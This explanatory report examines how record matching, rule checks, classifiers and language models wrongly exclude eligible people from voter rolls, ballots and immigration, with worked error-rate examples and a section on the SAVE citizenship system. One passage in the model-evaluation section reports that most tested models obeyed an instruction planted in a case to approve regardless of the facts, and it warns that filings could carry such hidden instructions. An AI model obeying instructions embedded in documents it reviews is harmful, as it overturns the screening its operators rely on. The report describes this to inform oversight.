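# Wrongful exclusion when language models and other software screen eligibility for political participation

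## What an eligibility screen does and what its mistakes cost

An eligibility screen sorts people or filings into those an authority accepts and those it flags as possibly unqualified. Election offices run these screens on voter rolls, nomination papers and petitions, and immigration agencies run them on applications for visas and citizenship. Wrongful exclusion occurs when a screen flags someone who does qualify and nobody corrects the mistake in time. That person may lose a vote, a place on the ballot, or the legal status on which political rights depend.

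Most large screening systems in use compare database records, apply written rules or read images. Language models, which are AI systems trained on text, are used mainly to read, translate and summarise documents, or in experiments. A survey of local election officials in the United States by the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, found that AI use in their offices had doubled since 2025, most commonly for drafting social media posts and creating graphics.

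### The gates and the steps behind them

The eligibility screen most people encounter is voter registration. An office checks age, residence, citizenship and, in many places, criminal record when a person applies, and checks again whenever it reviews the roll to remove ineligible voters. Candidates go through a different screen when they submit a nomination paper, the form that enters their name in an election. A petition puts a candidate or a proposal on the ballot if enough registered voters sign it, so the office has to check the signers. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, lists forged petition signatures as a form of fraud, alongside voting by noncitizens, minors and non-residents. Decisions on visa and citizenship applications come earlier and determine who may live in a country and who may eventually vote there.

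Eligibility checks differ in the person's default status, which is how the person is treated while the question is still open. Under the British election rules in *Part II Stages Common to Contested and Uncontested Elections*, a candidate for the UK Parliament stands nominated as soon as the papers and the deposit are in, unless the returning officer, who runs the local election, finds the paper invalid on one of a limited set of grounds. American voters who are already on the roll have similar protection. State officials generally notify them and offer a chance to correct the record before removing a name, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Voter Registration Records and List Maintenance for Federal Elections*. A visa applicant has no such protection, because there is no visa without a decision and a long enough delay has the effect of a refusal.

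Eligibility screens follow much the same steps. A person fills in a form, and a clerk or a scanner turns it into data. Mistakes begin at this stage, and the National Research Council's *Improving State Voter Registration Databases* (2010) lists illegible handwriting, unanswered questions, smudged forms and keying errors among the sources of bad data. The software then compares the data with something else and flags any disagreement.

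An official may review the flag, perhaps by checking the handwritten original to see whether a clerk misspelled the name. This works well when there are few applications, but the Council warned that such manual checks can break down when applications pile up just before the registration deadline. The systems used for verification can also be unavailable at that time. The Social Security Administration often did its system maintenance over a holiday weekend in mid-October, weeks before November elections, and some state databases could not accept a new form at all while verification was unavailable.

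If the flag stands after review, the office sends a notice. States that use SAVE, the US Department of Homeland Security's system for checking citizenship, have agreed to a similar sequence. ProPublica reviewed copies of 12 state agreements and reported that officials must take further steps to verify a result, then contact the voter for proof of citizenship if doubt remains. The person can usually appeal the outcome to the office, a board or a court. Exclusion becomes final when the appeal fails or the time for it runs out. An eligible person is excluded only if all these steps fail to correct the mistake, so the harm a screen does depends on the whole procedure as well as the software.

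### Four kinds of software

| Software | What goes in | What comes out | A typical false flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record matching | Name, birth date and parts of identity numbers, plus a second database | Match, no match, or a score for how alike two records are | Two voters who share a name and a birth date |
| Fixed rules | The fields of a form or record | Pass or fail on each written condition | A valid form with a mistyped date |
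| Trained classifier | Measurements, or an image such as a signature | A score learned from past cases | A genuine signature that has changed with age |
| Language model | The text of a filing and a written instruction | A written judgment, often with reasons | A valid document in an unusual format |

The databases usually used for record matching don't share a unique number for every person. Without a driver's licence number or a full Social Security number, matching can only estimate how likely it is that two records belong to the same person. The National Research Council gives the example of an applicant who registers as Tom T Bowden. The closest Social Security record has the same birth date and last four digits of the Social Security number but the name Taylor T Bowden, and the algorithm the Social Security Administration used at the time would return "no match". A clerk who saw both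 records could ask whether Tom's middle name is Taylor.

The kind of matching error that excludes eligible people depends on the list being checked. A new applicant needs to match a motor vehicle or Social Security record, so a missed match can keep an eligible person off the roll. When the office compares its existing roll with a list of felons or of the dead, a false match can remove an eligible voter. Looser matching, such as accepting Liz for Elizabeth, therefore helps new applicants but puts registered voters at greater risk of wrongful removal.

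A fixed rule is a condition written down in advance, such as a minimum age or a number of signatures. Anyone can see which condition a person failed to meet, but the rule can still go wrong if the data are inaccurate or the rule is badly drafted. Indiana law, for instance, required local registrars to cancel a registration if the first name, last name and birth date matched those on a newer registration in another state. Goel, Meredith and colleagues (2020) tested the effects of a rule like this in *One Person, One Vote*, and their results are discussed below.

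Developers train a classifier on past cases whose answers they know, such as signatures that experts have marked as genuine or forged. The classifier gives each new case a score, and somebody has to decide how high the score must be to flag the case. Unless adjusted, standard learning methods aim for overall accuracy. Elkan (2001) points out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that this amounts to choosing the more probable answer, regardless of how serious each kind of mistake is.

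A language model can handle material that fits no field on a form, such as a letter of explanation or a foreign birth certificate. Given the text and an instruction ("decide whether this paper meets the following conditions"), it writes a verdict. An office can also ask it for a percentage, but the figure is of little use until someone has checked it against known outcomes. The model's answer can change with the wording of the instruction, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same result for the same fields. The method for counting errors is the same for all four kinds.

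### Counting the errors

A false flag marks an eligible person or valid filing as ineligible or doubtful. A missed case is an ineligible person or invalid filing that the screen lets through. The base rate is the share of everyone screened who is actually ineligible, and flag precision is the share of flags that are correct.

In an invented example, one million people apply, and 0.1% of them are ineligible. The screen correctly classifies 99% of the ineligible people and 99% of the eligible people.

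| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Eligible | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,980 | 989,020 | 1,000,000 |

The screen catches nearly everyone it should. Yet only 990 of its 10,980 flags are correct, a flag precision of about 9%, because 1% of a very large group outnumbers 99% of a very small one. In general, with base rate *b*, the share *s* of ineligible people whom the screen flags, and the share *f* of eligible people whom it flags:

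flag precision = *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

If the base rate were 10%, the same screen would have a precision of about 92%. To reach 95% precision at a base rate of 0.1%, the screen could wrongly flag only about 52 of the 999,000 eligible applicants, or roughly one in 19,000.

A base rate of 0.1% is high enough to be fair for a voter roll. SAVE flagged 0.04% of voters as noncitizens in one set of checks that ProPublica described. That share includes any false flags and leaves out any noncitizens the system missed.

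Classifiers can also mislead because developers often train them on equal numbers of eligible and ineligible cases, to get enough of the rare ineligible ones. Elkan proved how to convert a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that nothing else about the two populations differs. One multiplies the odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old. If a classifier trained on a balanced set gives a score of 99%, the odds that the applicant is ineligible are 99 to 1. Among applicants of whom 1 in 1,000 is ineligible, the odds become 99 to 999, or about 9% again. An official who takes the 99% at face value overstates the probability of ineligibility by a factor of eleven.

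Real records show the same pattern. Goel and colleagues looked for double voting in the 2012 US presidential election, where about three million pairs of vote records shared a first name, last name and birth date. They estimated that 97% of the votes in these pairs came from two different people. The figure was 99.5% among states that pooled partial Social Security numbers, which allowed a more direct check. They estimated that about one voter in 4,000 voted twice, and noted that a 1.3% clerical error rate in marking who had voted would be enough to explain all of these apparent double votes. Cancelling the older of two matching registrations, as Indiana's law required, could have impeded about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented.

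Published reports often confuse these quantities. In a Bipartisan Policy Center study of four jurisdictions, 22% of the people SAVE flagged turned out to be citizens, according to News From The States' *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (2026), so flag precision was about 78%. Nissenbaum (2026), in *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable*, describes the same study as finding that SAVE misidentified at least one in five American voters as noncitizens, which taken literally would mean a fifth of the electorate rather than a fifth of the people flagged. The Washington Times (2026) reported a government accuracy rate of 98% for SAVE in 2025, but that is how often agency staff verified records correctly in manual reviews, not the share of flagged voters who are noncitizens.

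### When excluding someone is worth the risk

Whether 9%, 78% or any other probability justifies excluding a person depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that the person is ineligible, C_exclude the cost of shutting out someone eligible and C_admit the cost of letting in someone ineligible. Excluding the person has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_exclude, and admitting the person has an expected cost of *p* × C_admit. Exclusion is the cheaper course only if

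(1 − *p*) × C_exclude < *p* × C_admit

and rearranging gives

*p* > C_exclude / (C_exclude + C_admit).

This is the simplest case of Elkan's threshold, in which correct decisions carry no penalty. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so nobody has to put a money value on a lost vote. If a wrongful exclusion is 20 times as bad as a wrongful admission, the flagging threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. If the two are equally bad, it is 50%. If a wrongful admission is 20 times as bad, the threshold falls below 5%. A bank reasons in roughly this way when it refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

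In the million-applicant example, suppose the office excludes everyone with a flag. If a wrongful exclusion is 20 times as bad as a wrongful admission, and one wrongful admission counts as one unit of harm, the false flags do 199,800 units of harm and the ten missed cases do 10. Admitting everyone would do 1,000. Even if the two mistakes are equally bad, the screen does ten times as much harm as admitting everyone. Automatic exclusion makes sense here only to someone who thinks a wrongful admission is more than ten times as bad as a wrongful exclusion.

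The calculation changes if a flag leads to a letter instead of a removal. A false flag then puts an eligible person to the trouble of answering, and it excludes those who never see the letter, cannot find their papers or answer too late. With the trouble of answering left out and the ratio still at 20 to 1, sending the letters is worthwhile in the example if fewer than about one in 200 of the eligible people who get one end up excluded. That condition is demanding, and whether an office meets it depends more on its reviewers and deadlines than on its software. The difference between a letter and a removal also explains how the Bipartisan Policy Center could conclude, as Nissenbaum reports, that SAVE performs poorly as the sole arbiter of citizenship but still has value as an initial screen.

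### The dispute over the cost ratio

The ratio of 20 to 1 is invented, and no study can determine the true one. The National Research Council declined to judge whether a state should prefer a complete roll, with every eligible voter on it, or an accurate one, with no ineligible names. Flanders argues in *How to Think About Voter Fraud (and Why)* that the dispute over voter fraud is about norms as much as numbers, since two people could agree on every statistic and still disagree on whether a new check is worth having.

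One reason to weight exclusion more heavily is that an election happens once. An office can restore a registration the following week, but the voter has still missed the vote. A counted illegal ballot is just as hard to take back, though, since nobody can tell it apart from the others. Wrongful exclusion also harms one identifiable person, while the harm of an extra ballot is spread thinly over the whole electorate. Flanders uses this difference to argue that the two errors should be treated differently. In that account, a low level of fraud is like the small errors that occur in any count, and it threatens an election's legitimacy only when there is enough of it to change the result. Denying someone the right to take part is a serious harm even when it happens to few people.

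False flags often fall more heavily on some groups than others, whereas errors spread evenly would do little damage. Matching on name and birth date will flag people with common names more often. Citizenship checks can catch recently naturalised citizens whose old records still list them as foreign. The National Research Council observed that human reviewers can make the imbalance worse, for example by being slower to clear voters with common Hispanic surnames. A group that bears most of the errors loses some of its influence on the result, as well as the individual votes. Fraud could also skew the result if the illegal votes all went one way.

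The opposing argument is that every ineligible vote cancels a valid one. Its supporters cite *Reynolds v. Sims*, in which the US Supreme Court held in 1964 that "debasement or dilution" of a vote's weight can deny the right to vote as effectively as a ban. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Hypothetical Vote Dilution Claims and State Constitutions* replies that *Reynolds* concerned districts of unequal population, where some eligible voters had far more voting power than others. Most lawsuits using the argument against lenient election rules went to federal court, and none has ultimately succeeded. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court rejected a version of it because nobody could know which party the disputed ballots would favour, but a few lower courts have accepted it at a preliminary stage.

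The courts' reluctance does not change how each error affects the margin. An illegal vote for one candidate shifts the margin by one, and so does the loss of a legal vote for the opponent. Counting only the effect on the tally, the ratio between the two errors is 1 to 1. Any argument for giving wrongful exclusion more weight has to rest on what else the excluded person loses.

Confidence in the voter rolls also matters. In *Purcell v. Gonzalez* (2006), the Supreme Court worried that fear of fraud drives honest citizens out of the democratic process and breeds distrust of government. If so, a visible check might have some value even when it catches almost no one. Goel and colleagues draw a different lesson from the same passage, that measuring fraud and telling the public about it matters even more when fraud is rare. A screen that sends thousands of mistaken letters can also reduce trust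 among the people who receive them.

At low base rates, the disagreement matters less than its intensity suggests. Someone who fully accepts the cancellation argument, and so sets the ratio at 1 to 1, should still reject automatic exclusion in the million-applicant example. Someone who defends cancelling the older registration in the data that Goel and colleagues studied would have to think one double vote is worse than about 300 lost lawful votes.

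### Margins and minimums

This section has so far treated the harm from each mistake as fixed, but in an election it also depends on how close the result is. *The Problem of Voter Fraud* (Gilbert, 2015) explains that illegal votes can change the winner only if they exceed the margin of lawful votes between the candidates. Five illegal votes could overturn a lawful lead of two but not a lead of ten.

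Wrongful exclusions can shrink that lead. In Gilbert's example, candidate A has 13 lawful votes, and candidate B has 10 lawful votes and 2 fraudulent ones, so A wins 13 to 12. A voter identification law then halves the fraud but also keeps some lawful voters at home, leaving each candidate with 9 lawful votes and B with 1 fraudulent one. B now wins 10 to 9 because of the fraudulent vote. Gilbert acknowledges that the effects are exaggerated for clarity and that real laws probably deter far smaller shares of both kinds of vote. The same reasoning applies to any screen that removes lawful voters along with unlawful ones.

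The cost ratio also depends on the margin of victory. In a landslide, neither kind of mistake changes who wins, so the main harm is the excluded voter's own loss and the ratio is high. In a near tie, the effect on the outcome can outweigh everything else and move the ratio towards 1 to 1. An office that cleans its roll months ahead does not know how close the election will be.

Signature minimums produce a sharper jump. Suppose a petition needs 10,000 valid signatures and a campaign submits 11,000, of which 10,300 are valid. If the screen catches every invalid signature, it can also wrongly reject 300 valid ones and the petition still qualifies. One more false flag keeps the candidate off the ballot, and all 10,300 valid signers have signed for nothing. This petition would therefore qualify at a false flag rate of 2% but fail at 3%. Missed invalid signatures help the campaign, because each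 one makes up for a valid signature that was wrongly rejected.

Small signature minimums leave even less room for error. East Cambridgeshire District Council's checklist for UK Parliament candidates calls for ten subscribers, the local electors who sign a nomination form. If an official wrongly strikes out one of the ten, the candidate has to submit a corrected form before nominations close.

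## How language models perform when asked to judge eligibility

A language model could check a scanned nomination form against the rules, as election staff do. The office would give the model a prompt (the input it responds to) containing the rule, the form and an instruction to decide whether the candidate qualifies and explain why. The model would pick out the relevant facts, such as a date of birth, and compare them with the rule. It would then write a label (qualified, not qualified or unclear) and a few sentences of reasons, and other software would use the label to sort the form.

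Governments use language models to summarise or translate asylum interviews and voter lists, rather than to judge who qualifies. Most evidence on how well models judge eligibility therefore comes from experiments, most of which concern welfare benefits and immigration rather than elections.

### One misread date

Suppose Ilona Varga wants to stand for her local council in an invented country where candidates must be at least 18 on nomination day, 9 April 2026. She was born on 2 January 2008, so she is old enough. She writes the date as 02.01.2008, with the long upstroke on the 1 that many European schools teach. On the scan, the 1 in the month looks like a 7, and the model reads 2 July 2008, which would make her 17.

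After misreading the date of birth, the model applies the right rule, correctly works out that someone born on 2 July 2008 is still 17 on 9 April 2026, and labels the form "not qualified". It explains that the candidate will not turn 18 until July. An official who checks this reason against the rule finds nothing wrong, because the mistake is in the date the model read. If the office sends its letter on the last afternoon, Varga loses her candidacy over a form she filled in correctly. The office could easily have caught the error by having the software show the date it read beside an image of the handwriting.

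Even rare reading errors add up on long forms. A nomination form with ten subscribers might have 35 entries to read. If a model reads each one correctly 99% of the time and the mistakes are independent, about 30% of forms contain at least one misreading (1 − 0.99³⁵). Many of these misreadings would do no harm, but a misread elector number can get a signature rejected, which leaves a candidate who submitted exactly ten one short.

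Someone whose name is normally written in Cyrillic or Arabic may have one Latin spelling on a passport and another on the electoral register. Record matching software has a set tolerance for such differences, which an office can look up and test. If the office instead asks a language model whether two names "refer to the same person", the tolerance depends on the model and may vary from one form to the next.

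Sometimes the document doesn't contain the fact that decides the case. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used language models to read 600 Canadian court and tribunal decisions and sort refugee claims into late and timely ones. Of the 555 relevant decisions, the process classed 46 as late, 337 as timely and 172 (31%) as unclear. If the instructions had allowed only "late" or "timely", the models would have had to guess in all 172. Decisions normally state the outcome of the case outright, and a larger and a smaller model disagreed about it in only one of the 555.

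A model that checks officials' work has the same limit. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system that reviews case files for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, after a caseworker has made a preliminary decision. The simulation assumes that the model can spot a data-entry error but not income an applicant never reported, because nothing in the file would point to it. The model would find it just as hard to spot a wrong refusal based on a missing document.

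### Old rules and other states' rules

A model can take the rule from the prompt or from what it learned in training. Relying on training is risky. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) tested two recent models on the income limits for Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. These limits differ by state. Feng asked each model twice for three of the limits in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, without letting it look anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct limit for pregnant women and infants in 48% to 68% of answers, and for parents in only 21% to 28%.

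Many wrong answers were real limits for the wrong state or year. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current limit on both attempts for 25 of the 153 questions, such as New York's figure for infants in New Mexico. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10 questions. For parents, the most common repeated error was the state's own limit from an earlier year. These mistakes are harder to spot than invented figures because an official who half remembers the rules may well recognise the number.

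Language models still make mistakes when they can look up the rules. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests how well models with tools for finding information help people navigate SNAP. The best model in October 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 77%. On an earlier version of the test in June, the best model answered 72% of questions correctly, and Vals AI concluded that how models used their tools mattered more than what they already knew. Answering a beneficiary's questions is a broader task than checking one form against one rule, so these scores probably understate how well a model could check a form if given a short, well-chosen extract of the law.

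Newer models handle at least one kind of outdated rule better than older models did. *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions* (Guarino) describes a test by Propel, a company that works on benefits software, which asked whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could get SNAP. In 37 states and the District of Columbia, SNAP has no asset limit. The better models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, answered "maybe" and listed the 13 states that do have a limit. Answering "no" would have wrongly treated the savings as disqualifying in most of the country.

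An election office could avoid much of this by copying the current rule into every prompt, provided that somebody updates the copy when the law changes. It might also add past decisions as examples. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that showing models earlier cases with their recorded outcomes shifted decisions on close calls towards those outcomes in four of seven models. Wrong outcomes in the earlier cases carried over into the decisions of a model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and neither of two instructions meant to prevent this removed the effect. The test used invented requests chosen because they were close calls for the DeepSeek model, so the effect on routine forms may be smaller. Still, if an office included Varga's rejection among its examples, the model could repeat the error for another candidate whose case was close.

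### Rules with exceptions

The strongest models are accurate when they are given the right rule and the right facts. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) gave models the text of a rule and a list of facts about an applicant, and asked whether the applicant was eligible. Two of the four sets of cases came from British naturalisation, one on the Life in the UK test and the other on the English language requirement. Every model they tried on the Life in the UK set got all 56 cases right. The table shows results for the English requirement and for an invented law on certifying spacecraft crews, which had three levels of nested exceptions.

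| Model | English requirement (43 cases) | Crew law, March 2026 (68 cases) | Crew law, April 2026 (68 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 68 | not rerun |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 61 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 62 | 60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 | 51 | not rerun |
| GPT-5-nano | 21 | 22 of 48 | not rerun |

GPT-5-nano, the cheapest model tested, made 22 mistakes on the English requirement, and in every one it rejected an eligible person. An office with thousands of forms and a small budget might well choose a similar model.

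The harder cases had the form "A is required, unless B applies, unless C cancels B". For instance, a crew member over the age limit might qualify through a veterans' exemption but lose it on certain missions. In March, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused seven of the 68 applicants. Simpson and colleagues ran those seven cases ten times each, and the model refused every time. They then instructed it to consider each exemption separately. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also approved 20 people who did not qualify, and its overall accuracy dropped from 90% to 65%.

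By April the same model, under the same name and with the same prompt, got 67 of the 68 right, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had become slightly worse. The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 got all 68 right. These are no longer the newest models, so these particular failures are in the past. But the change within a few weeks still matters to an election office, which may test a model in January and rely on it in April.

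The three authors work at Aethis, whose rule-checking software competes with the language models in the test and agreed with the answer key in every case. The software runs the same formal rules that make up the answer key, so its perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Aethis is trying the software out with British immigration solicitors, who still make the decisions. The findings about the models' errors are more credible, and an immigration solicitor wrote the naturalisation cases. *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency in Neurodevelopmental Disorders* (2026) also found models slightly less generous than physicians and psychologists in decisions on disability certification, though the experts may have been lenient rather than the models strict.

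Simpson and colleagues calculate that a perfect score on 43 cases is also compatible with a true accuracy as low as 92%. When a test produces no errors, the true error rate is, with 95% confidence, below roughly three divided by the number of cases. Showing that a model meets the one-in-19,000 standard from the million-applicant example would therefore take about 57,000 eligible test cases without a wrong flag.

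### Choosing without a rule

Some eligibility decisions leave room for judgment, and some experiments have asked models to decide by judgment alone. In *Digital Gatekeepers*, Mao and Zhao (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play a US immigration officer choosing between two invented applicants, who differed in job, education, English ability, country of origin and five other respects. They collected answers to 10,000 such pairs and compared them with the choices people made in an earlier survey experiment.

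The models' preferences were much the same as the human participants' but stronger. Mao and Zhao's statistical model predicts that GPT-4 would choose a doctor over an otherwise identical janitor about 93% of the time, compared with 67% for the human participants. GPT-4 would choose someone with a US job contract over someone who planned to look for work about 99% of the time, compared with 65%. GPT-4 almost always turned down anyone who had once entered the country illegally. Both models also preferred women to men.

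These results don't measure accuracy, because the task had no correct answer. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may not choose the same way. But the study shows that a model given a vague instruction can fill the gap with its own preferences. An official who asks a model whether a candidate is "suitable", or whether an applicant has "sufficient ties" to a country, invites it to do this, and it will then apply those preferences to everyone.

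*Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on questionnaires that homeless households in St. Louis had answered between 2021 and 2024. Each model picked the more vulnerable of two households at a time, and the study combined many such comparisons into rankings of 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people. It ran the whole process twice for each model.

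The two rankings from the same model agreed only weakly. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, agreement between runs ranged from 0.13 to 0.25 for a Llama model and from 0.03 to 0.48 for a DeepSeek model. The models' agreement with the two scoring systems St. Louis used was close to zero and sometimes negative. The researchers also checked which households had received intensive housing help. Among single adults, the main scoring system ranked a household that got help above one that did not about 69% of the time, compared with 62% for Llama and 51% or 52% for DeepSeek. For families and young people, neither the scoring systems nor the models did much better than chance.

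Some of this instability comes from the models being small, with only seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). When Pokharel and colleagues gave larger models ten published pairs of households, each model mostly made the same choice every time it saw a given pair, although the models differed from one another. The researchers used small models for the questionnaires because the data were confidential and could not leave their computers. An election office with confidential voter files could face the same restriction and end up using a weaker model than those that do well in published tests.

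### The same facts, a different answer

Newer models answer more consistently, but how much more depends on the model and its settings. In Feng's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same figure twice for 93% of questions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 for 77%. Feng could set GPT-5.6 Sol to give its most probable answer, but could not do this for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

Some companies now sell models that return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) asked five of these models 50 comparison questions twice each. Four made the same choice both times on every question, and the fifth did so on 96% of them. Jev 1.14 was one of the four, but it was correct on between 73% and 84% of items in separate accuracy tests of general judging tasks.

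Running a model again is a poor substitute for an appeal. Claude Opus 4.6 refused the same seven eligible applicants in all 70 attempts. A rerun can reveal cases where the model's answer varies, but the model would probably misread Varga's birth date every time.

Answers can also change with wording that has nothing to do with eligibility. In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) added the same question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. A hundred of their questions were about US government benefits, and each contained all the facts needed to answer it. Llama 3 and Qwen 3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible than to tell men, although the rules do not depend on gender.

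The experiment varied only the conversation before each question, and some people may have stated their identity outright in those conversations. The researchers counted a question as sensitive to identity if the probability of a "yes" differed by a statistically detectable amount. With thousands of conversations, even a very small difference is detectable, and about five in 100 questions would meet this standard by chance for any one group. The study is good evidence that models react to who seems to be asking, but weaker evidence of how many people would get a different decision.

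A larger test, *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, November 2026), helps with the second point. Priest had two models rewrite American consumers' complaints about financial companies, each in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and home area but kept the facts the same. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini and a version of Jev then decided whether the company should pay the customer, take some other action or do nothing.

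On 1,000 complaints reserved for the final test, writing like an older, better educated or wealthier person made a payment slightly more likely, but never by more than half a percentage point. But individual decisions were less stable, with two versions of the same complaint leading to different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. Rewriting the complaints sometimes changed a fact by mistake, but decisions still differed among rewrites in which two other models found no such change.

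Priest also tried converting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. For GPT-4o-mini, this removed 94% of the gaps between educational groups and 87% of those between social groups, but it reversed two of the gaps for Jev and did not make individual decisions more stable. An audit that compares only group averages would therefore pass a system that still treats two people with identical facts differently.

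Emotional appeals seem to matter less. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models cases with clear rules, such as a mortgage application with a credit score just below the minimum, and added either a hardship story or a neutral passage of similar length. The decisions hardly differed. In a further test of five immigration cases, the hardship stories shifted decisions by 0.8 percentage points. In other research, people given comparable stories changed their minds far more often, so a model may be the fairer judge on this point.

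When the researchers inserted an instruction to approve regardless of the facts, seven of the same eight models followed it. A candidate or petitioner could try to hide such an instruction in a filing, which would lead to missed cases rather than false flags. Models also have biases that tests built around fixed rules do not reveal. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, searched for everyday questions that draw out different answers by sex, race or religion. They found some for every model they examined, with GPT-5 the least biased. Because they chose the questions to elicit bias, the results are weak evidence of how often it would appear in routine screening.

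### Reasons and confidence

A language model's written explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, even though it makes the model seem easier to check than a matching score does. When Mao and Zhao asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about their preferences, the models suggested that applicants from Iraq, Sudan and Somalia might need extra security checks. In the 10,000 choices, GPT-4 was slightly more likely to pick an applicant from Iraq or Sudan than one from India, the comparison country. An official who had only the interview answers would have expected a bias that the choices did not show, and could also miss a bias that they did show.

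An accurate explanation can still do harm if it is incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), which examines how models explain refusals, warns that an applicant told only one of three disqualifying reasons may fix that problem, reapply and be refused again. Someone claiming a benefit would lose time and money, but someone seeking nomination might receive the second refusal after the deadline. The paper recommends giving applicants every reason, or at least telling them that there are others.

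A model's stated confidence should be tested separately. About 95% of the answers it gives with "95%" confidence should be correct, and the test set should contain the same share of ineligible people as the real applicants, for the reason Elkan's odds calculation shows. Simpson and colleagues asked only for a verdict and reasons, so the title *Confidently Wrong* refers to fluent, repeated errors rather than percentages. Even a well-tested confidence figure may not reveal the mistake in Varga's case, because a model that has misread the month as July can correctly calculate from that date that she is 17 and report high confidence.

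### Sorting public comments

US federal agencies have begun to use language models on public comments. An agency that proposes a regulation must normally invite comments and respond to them, and the final rule rests on an official record that includes them. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Department of Health and Human Services has run a pilot that relies on human review of the models' work. Commenting requires no eligibility check, but if a model files an argument under the wrong heading, an official who reads only the model's summary will never see the argument, and the person who made it has in effect not taken part.

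Najera and colleagues tested how well four models could classify 1,260 comments as for or against a rule on which foods shops must stock to accept SNAP. On the 150 comments checked against human labels, the models agreed with the humans 93% to 96% of the time. If that rate held for the whole set, each model would have recorded the wrong position for about 55 to 90 people.

The models differed much more over what the comments were about. Averaged over five versions of the prompt, GPT-5.4 sorted them into 237 themes and Mistral Medium into 137. Changing the model altered the themes more than rewording the prompt did, although some of the difference may come from models using different words for the same idea. A fixed list of 17 categories written by experts removed most of the deeper disagreement, but Najera and colleagues argue that it hid the differences rather than settling them. When a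 human annotator reviewed 40 comments alongside the models' labels, the annotator often gave a reading that no model had offered. An agency that chose its model only by accuracy on "for" and "against" would miss these differences in interpretation.

Software that flags comments as machine-written would raise a further problem, because the agency needs to know whether a real person holds the opinion, whoever or whatever wrote the words. A campaign can invent people and post thousands of comments in their names, but a real person may also use a chatbot to translate a comment or fix its grammar. The agency would be wrong to discard that person's comment even if the detector correctly identified it as machine-written. People writing in a second language probably use such tools more than others do, so their genuine comments would be flagged more often.

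## Citizenship checks on United States voter rolls

Only citizens may vote in US federal elections, but voter rolls usually contain no proof of citizenship. In most states, applicants just swear on the form that they are citizens. To check, an office has to compare its roll with records kept elsewhere. Since 2025, many offices have done this through Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a service run by US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the branch of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that decides citizenship applications. State voting agencies had sent SAVE more than 46 million queries by October 2025, and in May 2026 The Washington Times put the number of names at about 60 million.

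### From benefits offices to voter rolls

SAVE opened in 1987, after Congress told the immigration service to set up a way to check the immigration status of people applying for public benefits. A typical user was a benefits clerk, who could look up an applicant's status using the number on their green card, which is issued by the immigration authorities.

Election offices could also use SAVE but rarely did, for reasons described in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice* (Friedman and Orey, 2026). Each query cost money and covered one person, and the office had to supply an immigration number, which it seldom had. SAVE also had no link to Social Security records, so it could not confirm anything about people born in the United States, who make up most of the electorate.

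USCIS removed these obstacles in 2025, after a March executive order told DHS to give states free access to systems for checking voters' citizenship. It dropped the fee for state and local agencies, let them upload lists of thousands of people, and connected SAVE to Social Security and passport records. It also began accepting Social Security numbers in place of immigration numbers. At first an office needed the full number, but later it needed only the last four digits, which voter registration forms commonly ask for. By October 2026, according to Friedman and Orey, 101 election offices in 29 states had registered to use SAVE to check voters.

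The changes also widened the group of people SAVE could flag. Benefits offices mostly queried people who had shown them immigration papers. A state that uploads its whole voter roll queries millions of people, nearly all of them citizens, so the proportion of noncitizens is far lower.

### How a query becomes a letter

The state uploads a file containing each voter's name, birth date and, usually, Social Security number. SAVE opens a separate case for every line and sends the details to the Social Security Administration. According to DHS's *Privacy Act of 1974; System of Records* (2025), the public notice for the system, the reply marks as true or false whether the number, name and birth date each match. It also includes a one-letter citizenship code: A for a US citizen, B for a legal immigrant who may work, C for one who may not, and three more letters for students, people with conditional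 status and "other". Some records have no code, and for these the reply can only indicate that the person was born abroad.

If the Social Security file contains an immigration number, SAVE uses it to search DHS's own records, which are more likely to show that someone has become a citizen. As of December 2025, SAVE could not search DHS files without that number, according to *What Is the SAVE System?*, an explainer from Campaign Legal Center, a voting rights group critical of this use of SAVE. Social Security often doesn't have the number, so many results rest on Social Security data alone.

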